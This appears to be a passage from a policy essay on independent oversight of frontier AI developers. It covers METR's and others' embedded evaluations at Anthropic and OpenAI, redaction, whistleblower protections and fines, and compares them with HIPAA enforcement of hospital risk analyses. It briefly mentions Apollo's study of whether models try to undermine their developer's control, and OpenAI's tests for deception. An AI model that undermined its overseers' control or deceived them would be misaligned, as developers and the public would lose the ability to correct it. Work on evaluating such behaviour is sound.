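On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members get company equipment, a workspace and use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto a report.

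Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it lets outsiders read the evidence and report their conclusions because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR had already shown that an outsider with some private material can find flaws in a risk assessment. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected that the sample was small and the answer options were crude, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

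METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. But it held that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The hospital that encrypted its laptops because of a discount had the same problem, which could matter more with the next model.

The embedded team's first reports, published on 5 November, revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading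 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters here because one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI to help double the rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A desk auditor with only the public version would have seen a fairly clear "no" on whether they had crossed it.

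The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to give its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

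Redactions do not have to be this heavy. METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The difference is probably due to the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are very valuable to its rivals.

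Redaction would matter less if evaluators had an agreed standard. An auditor who reports that 198 of 200 laptops are encrypted doesn't need to publish the serial numbers, because any competent auditor would count them the same way. AI evaluators have no such standard for judging whether a company might lose control of its models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is therefore premature, and that companies should publish the evidence so that others can debate it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

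METR's November report supports that argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently, but they can't see it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access was narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its arrangement "not comparable" to employee-level access.

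Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developer's control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults.

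Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but work done mainly for the company's researchers shouldn't count as an outside check.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. If an employee not on Apollo's pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen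 the relationships over time.

Von Arx's point about staff is strong because employees can tell an evaluator what to ask for. Six risk analyses at OHSU, the university hospital, apparently missed an internet storage service. The useful question there was where people kept their files. An evaluator who may speak only to people on a company-approved list might never meet an employee who can answer that kind of question.

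Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The public would therefore learn from Transluce about a problem like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in only if the problem also appeared in a released model.

Some of the terms give the assessors more protection. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish a list of its access requests and whether OpenAI granted each one. Apollo's terms do not allow OpenAI to request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of the final reports should look first at the refused requests, which show what the assessors wanted to examine but could not.

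### What the law adds

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. After an unfavorable audit, a developer won't be able to stop being audited, as it could under a voluntary arrangement, but it will be able to look for a more lenient auditor.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two main exceptions. A company can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already assessed and at least as safe, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. An honest search could fail in such a small field, but a company could also make the search fail by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. Stan reports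 that Europe appointed 60 such experts in June 2026.

SB 813, which California's legislature passed in August 2026, would require the state's Government Operations Agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Certification could exclude incompetent evaluators, provided the state tests their work, as Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanners, rather than just reading their applications.

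*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report from November 2026, is a guide to implementing SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", roughly the people and organisations able to assess developers. They also single out some early choices for the state, such as how detailed a safety framework must be and which incident reports to prioritise. Both choices affect verification. For example, nobody can check a developer against a framework that contains no details.

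ARI and the Carnegie group disagree less than they seem to. The Carnegie group says SB 53 gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, while ARI objects that the act contains no routine for doing so. An official who receives a summary of a risk assessment can ask questions about it, but the act does not provide for sending an inspector to the company.

The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest, with OCR's desk audits as a reference point.

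| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator sees | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR desk audits | The government | OCR | Documents that the organisation sends | HHS, which published combined results |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; AI companies supply free use of their models | Anthropic | Internal tools and private data | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
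| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | OpenAI, which also approves each person | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce, after redactions, and only on released models |
| EU code of practice | Normally the company | The company | Enough to test the model for systemic risk | The AI Office gets available reports; publication is not guaranteed |

In all three AI arrangements, the developer picks its evaluator. OCR's auditors saw far less than METR does, but no hospital had chosen them.

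### Whether METR is independent enough

METR is funded mostly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing power from the companies it assesses. It also has a contract to advise the European AI Office.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses the social ties and that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

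Social ties between evaluators and developers are a problem, but hard to avoid. People who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often worked with, studied with or lived near the people who build them. Of the Carnegie report's 13 writers, for example, one works at Transluce, one has since joined Anthropic, and one has joined the California office that receives developers' risk summaries. A rule that excluded everyone with such connections might leave only evaluators who could not understand the evidence.

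Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. That challenge and the critical review in May are some evidence of METR's independence. But both times METR agreed that the overall risk was low, so it did not ask Anthropic to give up anything major. Its independence will face a harder test when it thinks a release should wait.

The most serious of the three objections is that a developer can withdraw an evaluator's access. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisor away, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish. A legislature could reduce this difference by requiring a developer to keep its evaluator for a fixed term and to explain any early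 dismissal to the state. Neither requirement would give a nonprofit power over releases.

### Staff as a source

Employees see things that a developer would never show a visitor, and they already know how the company works. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform its directors of the reports at least quarterly. Starting in 2027, the state's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports it has received.

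These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem or, on a plain reading, a METR evaluator working alongside employees. California's general whistleblower law fills some of the gap by protecting any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government, but a dangerous decision may be legal.

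Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards. "Illusion" seems too strong for a safety researcher who goes to the attorney general, since the act plainly protects that person. It is fair for most other staff, who may have heard that California protects AI whistleblowers without knowing that the act excludes them.

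On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust", that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

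Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and both sides could be partly right. OpenAI may have enforced a genuine rule about confidential material, and a company does need to be able to dismiss people who, for instance, leak its model weights. But that rule may also have kept METR from hearing something it needed. The three also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety inside the company. If colleagues now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, the evaluator loses information whatever the reason for the firings.

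SB 53 offers little help to somebody in Korbak's position. It protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues with authority over the problem, but not reports to outside evaluators. A safety researcher would have legal protection when taking a concern to the attorney general but not when taking it to METR, which is far more likely to understand it. Legislators could fix this by protecting reports to evaluators as well. They could perhaps include only state-certified evaluators, so that a developer would still have a remedy against someone who gave its secrets to a competitor.

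The contract terms that OpenAI and Apollo agreed on a month later address part of the problem. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This guards against claims from misinformed or aggrieved employees, but it also lets OpenAI keep Apollo from publishing an accurate account that only one person can give. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

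## Penalties, corrections and the incentive to do the work

An outside evaluator or an employee can expose a bad assessment, but neither can make the organisation do a better one. Regulators mostly rely on financial penalties to do that. Whether penalties work depends on how much the organisation expects to pay if it neglects the assessment, and on how much a proper one would cost.

### How OCR sets a penalty

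OCR can fine an organisation that won't settle, within a range that depends on how much the organisation was at fault. The official amounts in the table come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). The last column shows the lower yearly caps that OCR applies in practice, which HIPAA Guide's *HHS Increases Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts for 2025* has adjusted for inflation. Each cap covers all violations of one requirement in a calendar year.

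| Level of fault | Official range per violation | Official yearly cap | Cap OCR applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $36,506 |
| Reasonable cause | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $146,053 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $365,052 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

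The two columns of caps come from two readings of the same law. Congress listed four caps in 2009, but HHS decided that the highest one could apply at every level of fault. In its *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019), HHS accepted that four separate caps were the better reading and expected to correct the regulation. It still hasn't corrected it, although The HIPAA Journal reports that it hasn't withdrawn the notice either. The notice gives nobody a legal right to the lower caps. A future director could try to return to the higher ones, but would have to overcome the Fifth Circuit's ruling for MD Anderson.

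"Reasonable cause" covers an organisation that knew or should have known about the violation but did not act with wilful neglect. eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* defines wilful neglect as "conscious, intentional failure or reckless indifference" to the duty.

A missing risk analysis is a continuing violation, so each day without one counts as a new violation. At the minimum of $1,461 a day, a hospital with reasonable cause reaches the annual cap after 100 days, and the rest of the year adds nothing to the penalty. OCR can go back six years, so the most it could charge such a hospital for having no risk analysis in all that time is roughly $880,000, or about $13 million if the hospital had wilfully neglected the duty and left it uncorrected.

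Within these limits, OCR considers how many people the violation affected, how long it lasted and what harm it did. It also considers the organisation's compliance record and finances, including whether a fine would endanger patient care. That may be why the Guam Memorial Hospital Authority, a public hospital, paid only $25,000 to settle a ransomware investigation.

Two provisions reward organisations for doing better. OCR can't fine an organisation for a violation that wasn't due to wilful neglect and was fixed within 30 days of when the organisation knew, or should have known, about it. And since January 2021, HHS has had to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices, such as those in NIST's guidelines, in place for at least the previous 12 months. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, having them in place can lead to a smaller fine, an early end to an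 audit or lighter settlement terms. The 12-month condition is sensible because it excludes a hospital that adopts the practices just after an attack. But the prospect of a reduced fine is a weak incentive if the fine would have been small anyway.

### What a corrective action plan requires

Most organisations that pay OCR do so in a settlement, and the corrective action plan that comes with it can demand far more than the payment. The agreement that HHS signed in July 2026 with OSF Healthcare, the Illinois hospital system that paid $552,250, lasts two years and works like this:

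1. Within 60 days, OSF proposes the scope and method of a new risk analysis.
2. Within 90 days of OCR's approval, it submits the analysis, which must draw on a complete inventory of the systems that handle patient data. If OCR wants changes, OSF has 30 days to make them, and the exchange continues until OCR is satisfied.
3. Within 90 days of that approval, it submits a risk management plan with a timeline for its fixes. OCR can send this back too.
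4. Within 60 days of OCR approving the plan, OSF formally adopts it.
5. OSF does a second risk analysis before the two years are up, and OCR reviews it in the same way.

OSF must also investigate any employee who seems to have broken its privacy or security policies, and tell OCR about confirmed cases. An officer has to sign each yearly report as accurate after a reasonable inquiry. If OSF breaks the agreement and doesn't fix the problem within 30 days, OCR can fine it for the original violations, and OSF has agreed not to argue that too much time has passed.

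The deadlines add up to 300 days even if OCR approves every document on the day it arrives. OSF could meet all of them and still not adopt its plan until late April 2027, six years after it discovered the attack. It may well have fixed its worst weaknesses long before then, but the agreement doesn't require that.

The yearly reports must cover staff training and policy violations and include the officer's signature. OSF doesn't have to include proof that it made the fixes in its own plan, although OCR can ask for the records. OCR would learn more from a spot check of ten laptops than from a training certificate.

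According to Nixon Peabody's *OCR announces its third enforcement action involving ransomware* (2024), corrective action plans typically last two years, but Heritage Valley was given a three-year plan. The hospital in Guam was also given three years, and the supervised work probably cost it much more than the $25,000 it paid.

### Paying instead of correcting

An organisation doesn't have to accept such a plan. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that OCR make audited organisations correct their faults promptly, and OCR refused. Its first reason, given in an August 2024 letter printed in the inspector general's audit report, was that the HITECH Act lets an organisation pay a civil penalty instead of agreeing to a plan. Paying the penalty doesn't oblige the organisation to fix anything.

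OCR had therefore asked Congress for the power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it. OCR said a judge could, for example, order a hospital to notify patients of a breach or to take down patient records that had ended up on the public internet.

The inspector general replied that an organisation that has paid a penalty must still comply with HIPAA, which means correcting the fault. He supported the request for injunctions and wanted them to cover faults found in audits. In the meantime, he said, OCR should warn audited organisations that failing to correct a fault could lead to a review and a penalty.

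The inspector general seems to be right about the law. A fine covers past violations, and each further day of noncompliance is a new violation that OCR could also fine. A hospital that still didn't comply after its first fine could hardly claim reasonable cause, so the yearly cap on its fines would probably rise from about $146,000 to $2.2 million.

But a second fine requires somebody to go back and check, and OCR rarely followed up even on its own audits. A hospital facing a repair bill of $1 million might skip the repairs and hope that nobody returns. An injunction makes that much riskier, because defying a judge is contempt of court.

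### The caseload

OCR's letter also shows why nobody might return. It gives these figures for the US government's fiscal years:

| | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 130 | 91 |
| Complaints received | 11,426 | 46,401 |
| Complaints per investigator | 88 | 510 |
| Reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people | 2 | 721 |

The low point was 2022, when 60 investigators faced 51,779 complaints, or more than 860 each.

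OCR was arguing for a bigger budget, and its figures need some discounting. The complaints include civil rights cases as well as HIPAA ones, and OCR can close many without an investigation, for example because they came too late or concern somebody HIPAA doesn't cover. The duty to report breaches was new in 2010, so the growth in breach reports is weak evidence of growth in breaches. Still, OCR opens a review after every reported breach affecting 500 or more people. In 2023 that meant about eight new reviews for each investigator, on top of the complaints. Given that workload, it is not surprising that OSF settled almost five years after reporting its breach in October 2021.

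### What neglect costs a hospital

The expected penalty for neglecting a risk analysis is the chance that OCR examines the hospital, times the chance that the examination ends in a payment, times the payment.

Since OCR reviews every large breach and audits hardly anybody, the first number is roughly the chance of a large breach. Suppose this chance is 5% a year.

Public counts allow an estimate of the second number. McDonald Hopkins counted 16 agreements over a failed risk analysis in the first eight months of 2025, a rate of 24 a year, and OCR announced nine in the first ten months of 2026. Those rates equal about 1% to 3% of the 721 large breaches a year. Ransomware cases alone suggest a similarly low rate. HHS (2026) counted 21 OCR ransomware enforcement actions by July 2026, fewer than eight a year since the first in October 2023, while hacking accounted for 77% of the large breaches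 that organisations reported in 2023. These comparisons are crude because each settlement concerns a breach from years earlier, but 2% looks about right.

The eight 2026 settlements whose payments appear in the earlier table averaged about $384,000, so take $400,000 as the payment:

5% × 2% × $400,000 = **$400 a year**

If a real assessment costs the hospital $40,000 a year, the expected penalty of $400 a year is a hundredth of that. The $40,000 and the 5% are both invented, but either could be wrong by a factor of ten and the expected penalty would still be less than the cost of the assessment. The 2021 law might halve the fine for a hospital with good security, which would save it an average of $200 a year.

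OCR could not fix this just by being stricter after breaches. Only one hospital in 20 has a large breach in a given year, so even if every large breach led to a $400,000 payment, the expected penalty would be only $20,000 a year. Audits can also reach hospitals that haven't had a breach. If OCR audited one hospital in ten each year and charged $400,000 for an inadequate analysis, neglect would cost a hospital an average of $40,000 a year, the same as the assessment.

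Most hospitals have stronger reasons to avoid a breach than OCR enforcement. Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* reports IBM's 2026 estimate that the average health care breach costs $6.64 million. If a good assessment cut the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 4%, the hospital would save about $66,000 a year on average. That is more than the assessment costs, though the hospital would also have to pay for the safeguards. The drop to 4% is a guess, and IBM's average may be too high for an ordinary hospital. Managers who already believe that assessments prevent breaches have a reason to pay for one, but OCR enforcement gives those who doubt it almost no additional reason.

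This calculation leaves out some of OCR's influence. Most of its cases end with the organisation voluntarily correcting the fault and paying nothing, so many hospitals probably do a proper analysis after their first breach. But a hospital that expects no penalty for a first breach has less reason to do the analysis beforehand.

### One attack, two settlements

Hackers broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network in February 2023 through the systems of a physician group it had acquired. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Lehigh Valley Health Network Data Breach Lawsuit Settled for $65 Million*, they stole nude photographs of patients and other sensitive data, and published them on the dark web. Doctors had taken the photographs for clinical reasons. Fisher explains that the hackers began leaking them when the network did not pay the ransom quickly enough.

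| | Class action | OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Year of settlement | 2024 | 2026 |
| Amount | $65 million | $800,000 |
| Amount per patient (134,000 patients) | $485 | $6 |

The patients' lawsuit cost the network about 80 times as much as OCR's penalty, and two years sooner. The actual amount per person in the lawsuit differs slightly, because Claims Journal's *Lehigh Valley Health Network News* describes the class as including employees, and lawyers normally take a share. Fisher calls OCR's penalty relatively light and wonders whether OCR held back because the patients had already won so much, but OCR hasn't explained the amount.

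A $65 million settlement is unusual. *LVHN reaches $65 million settlement over patient data breach* quotes someone who believed it was the largest data breach settlement per person in US history, and few breaches expose anything as distressing as those photographs. But rare, very large payments can still account for most of the average cost. If the hospital in the earlier example had even a 1 in 500 chance of a settlement that size after a large breach, its expected cost would be $6,500 a year, 16 times what it expects to pay OCR.

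Private liability is also a flawed incentive to do a risk analysis because it arises only after harm occurs. The patients accused the network of inadequate security and of putting its own interests ahead of theirs by not paying the ransom. A hospital can lose such a case even if its analysis was excellent, and it owes patients no damages for skipping the analysis until hackers get in.

Liability also fails as an incentive to prevent the worst catastrophes an AI model could cause, because a developer can't pay out more than it owns. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt the developer, making the catastrophe worse adds nothing to what it expects to pay.

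### Fines under the AI laws

Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of how large the fines are. The company reported $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, or about $185 million a day.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
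| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days, if revenue is steady |

Illinois based its act on the same template as California's and New York's, so its fines are probably similar in size. The yearly audit that developers must pay for may add more to their costs than the fines do.

The New York and Illinois acts don't take effect until January 2027, so no one can have violated them yet. As of early December 2026, neither California's attorney general nor the European Commission seems to have announced a fine under the laws already in force. Even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold.

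A $1 million fine can still get a developer to publish a document. Suppose a model report takes $200,000 of staff time to write. Anyone can see that a report is missing, so a developer that skips it should expect to get caught, and writing it is cheaper than the fine.

Delaying a model is different, because a developer could profit from breaking its promise to wait even if it were certain to be caught. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size finishes a model that will add 1% to its revenue, and its framework requires it to wait 30 days for a safeguard. The developer would lose about $55 million in revenue by waiting. Much of that would have gone on computing and other costs, but if even a tenth is profit, the delay costs the developer more than five times California's maximum fine.

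So fines of this size can make developers produce the paperwork the law requires, but they are far too small to control the decisions the paperwork is supposed to be about. HIPAA counts each day as a separate violation. SB 53 does not, but adopting that rule would help, because releasing the model 30 days early could then cost up to $30 million.

The EU caps its fine at 3% of the previous year's turnover, so the cap is weakest against the companies that are growing fastest. A year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would bring in $68 billion, and 3% of that is about $2 billion. A fine that size might be large enough, since even a one-in-ten chance of paying it outweighs a delay that costs $55 million. But the cap depends on the year before, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion. A year at that rate gives a maximum fine of about $170 million, and a one-in-ten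 chance of paying that has an expected cost of $17 million, less than the cost of the delay.

Besides fines, a developer could face a lawsuit by a state attorney general, which would force it to hand over internal documents, and it might lose customers if it had misled them about safety. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, but they are hard to predict.

A regulator can also suspend the product. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven US industries, including health care, enforce security standards. One of the schemes it outlines for AI developers includes corrective action plans, graduated penalties, public disclosure of failures and the suspension of operations. It covers protection against theft and misuse, but the same tools would work for risk assessments. In the EU, Article 93 already lets the Commission restrict,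 withdraw or recall a model.

The penalty from a suspension scales with the size of the company. A developer that released a model 30 days early and then had to withdraw it for 30 days would have gained nothing by hurrying. But a suspension also hurts customers. If hospitals and banks have built the model into their systems, a regulator will hesitate to switch it off, and the developer will know that. It is therefore much easier to enforce a delay before release than a suspension after it.

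### Why vague promises become safer

Fines also strengthen the incentive that the state laws already give developers to make vague commitments. A developer that promised to delay a model's release if it reached a certain test score owes up to $1 million if the model reaches that score and the developer releases it on schedule anyway. A developer that promised only to take the test results into account probably owes nothing for the same release.

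A $1 billion fine would give a developer a strong reason to keep any specific promise it had made, but it would also encourage every developer to leave such promises out of its next framework. Deleting a sentence costs much less than delaying a model, so even a $1 million fine, which is far too small to change a release date, might lead developers to change what they promise.

The frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties are some evidence that this is happening. Anthropic's is less comprehensive than its voluntary policy, and OpenAI's doesn't tie any tier of cyber risk to a particular safeguard. But developers have other reasons to avoid firm promises, such as the competition that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

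One remedy is to make vagueness a violation too. New York's requirement to describe precautions "in detail" is a step towards that, since leaving out a threshold now also carries some risk. Another is for the regulator to approve the text before it counts. OCR already does this under its corrective action plans. It couldn't do so for every clinic in the country, but a state could do it for a handful of developers if it hired people who understood the frameworks.

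Fines can also be lighter for honest failures. Anthropic finished some evaluations three days late in 2024. If that deadline had been in a framework under SB 53, admitting the delay could have exposed the company to a penalty, and its lawyers might have advised it to promise evaluations "at appropriate intervals" next time. Under a rule like HIPAA's 30-day one, a developer that misses its own commitment without wilful neglect, reports the failure and corrects it within 30 days would pay nothing, while one that hides the failure would pay a large fine. The graduated penalties proposed by Mitch and colleagues could work similarly.

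A 30-day correction period would reduce the penalty for slightly breaching a specific promise, which is what a developer's lawyers worry about. It would suit a late evaluation or a missing section in a report. It shouldn't cover the release of a model's weights, which nobody can correct in 30 days.

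## How specific the legal duty should be

Regulators can punish a vague promise or send it back for rewriting, but a legislature can also leave less room for vagueness in the first place. It could give the hospital with 200 laptops any of these orders:

- An open duty: assess the risks to patient data, then reduce them to a reasonable level.
- A contents list: write an assessment that lists every device holding patient data, the threats to it, and a risk rating with reasons.
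- A fixed safeguard: encrypt every laptop, whatever the assessment finds.

Under an open duty, the hospital may file a template and never look for the laptops. A contents list makes the hospital look for them, but it can still describe the risk in full and not buy the encryption software. A fixed safeguard gets the laptops encrypted, but it wastes $12,000 a year if they hold no patient data, and it does not protect the backup drives that the law's drafters overlooked.

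Today the Security Rule mostly lets organizations decide how to meet its requirements. In January 2025, HHS published a proposal that would specify what a risk assessment must contain and require a fixed set of safeguards.

### The proposed Security Rule

| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | No particular form | A written list of technology assets, updated at least yearly |
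| Data flows | Covered only in guidance | A map of how ePHI moves through the organisation's systems |
| Risk analysis | "Accurate and thorough" | In writing, based on the inventory and map; must identify threats and vulnerabilities and rate each risk by likelihood and impact |
| Encryption | Addressable | Required, with limited exceptions |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone) | Not mentioned | Required, with limited exceptions |
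| Technical tests | No set tests | Vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year |
| Compliance check | Periodic evaluation | An audit at least once a year, which the organisation may do itself |

The proposal would also abolish the "addressable" category, so hospitals could no longer skip encryption by documenting why it was unreasonable for them. Much of the rest would turn HHS's existing guidance into law. That would make audits easier, because a missing network map is easier to spot than a poor risk analysis.

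According to Sidley, OCR's reasons included more breaches and cyberattacks, changes in how providers deliver care, deficiencies that kept turning up in its investigations, and court decisions that affected enforcement. The obvious candidate among those decisions is MD Anderson's victory in the Fifth Circuit, because the hospital relied on having "a mechanism" for encryption, and a plain duty to encrypt would rule out that defense.

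OCR's audits and investigations show that the open-ended duty failed, but they can't show that its wording was the cause. OCR rarely checked whether anyone complied, and an organisation that ignored a one-sentence duty may also ignore a much more detailed one. The 2016-2017 audits also give a reason to doubt that more detail is enough. HIPAA spells out at length what a privacy notice must contain, yet hardly any of the organisations audited on it fully complied.

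### The cost, and two opposite complaints

OCR estimated the cost at more than $9 billion in the first year and roughly $6 billion in each of the next four. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, so the first-year cost would average less than $9,000 each. That could exceed the entire security budget of a dentist with two computers. A large hospital could easily absorb $9,000, but its actual cost would be far higher.

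Providers might object to the rule even if they thought it would work, because it could prevent every large breach and still cost the industry more than it saved. At IBM's average of $6.64 million each, the 721 large breaches of 2023 would have cost about $4.8 billion. This rough estimate leaves out small breaches, understates the few enormous ones, and excludes patients' losses, which are the main reason to have the rule. It therefore doesn't settle whether the rule is worth its cost to the country.

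Paubox's *HHS regulatory agenda sets 2026 timeline for HIPAA updates*, a blog post by a company that sells secure email to health providers, reports calls to withdraw the whole proposal because of its cost. The makers of health record software complain instead that parts of it are too vague. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposal would require hospitals to encrypt in line with "prevailing cryptographic standards" and set passwords according to "current authoritative source recommendations", without specifying whose standards and recommendations apply.

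HHS presumably chose those words so that the rule would not go out of date. If researchers break an encryption method, it stops being "prevailing" and HHS doesn't have to amend the rule. The association reasonably replies that HHS's guidance on breach notices has long named particular NIST publications. The association would like the rule to name a federal programme that publishes security practices for health care. But a rule that names a source will go out of date unless somebody keeps the source current. This programme has published nothing new since 2024, and it last updated its main publications in 2023.

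### Still a proposal in December 2026

In November 2025, Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) described the rule as still on track for its May 2026 target. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the federal government's 2026 regulatory agenda lists the rule as a "long-term action". As of early December 2026, HHS had not finalised the rule, and the open duty remained in force.

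Lawyers interpret the delay differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish at least part of the rule. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* suggests that HHS may be narrowing the proposal, or that the current administration is reviewing a rule it inherited. If HHS published the rule unchanged in July 2027, organisations would have 240 days to comply, until early 2028.

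HHS did finalise a different HIPAA rule in November 2026, but it amends the Privacy Rule. It gives patients faster access to their records and covers sharing data with apps (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). It doesn't rewrite the duty to analyse security risks.

The Privacy Rule's history suggests that the security proposal could be revived. HHS proposed the privacy changes in 2021, at the end of President Trump's first term, and they remained pending throughout President Biden's (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). An earlier set of HIPAA changes took from July 2010 to January 2013. A legislature that writes technical detail into a rule should expect corrections to take about as long.

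### RAND's comparison of security rules

In a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch and colleagues compared HIPAA with the security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, payment cards and government contractors. They sorted requirements into three main types. Prescriptive rules specify the safeguard, outcome-based rules specify what the safeguard must achieve, and risk-informed rules make the safeguards depend on the threats an organisation faces. Most of the regimes mix these types, and Mitch and colleagues count HIPAA among them.

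Prescriptive rules seem to work best where organisations resemble each other or where a lapse would be very serious. The payment card industry can write detailed requirements because shops and banks handle the same kind of data. It also lets a firm use a different safeguard if the firm can show that the substitute achieves the same objective. A security manager told RAND that the rules for classified information were easier to follow because they were unambiguous.

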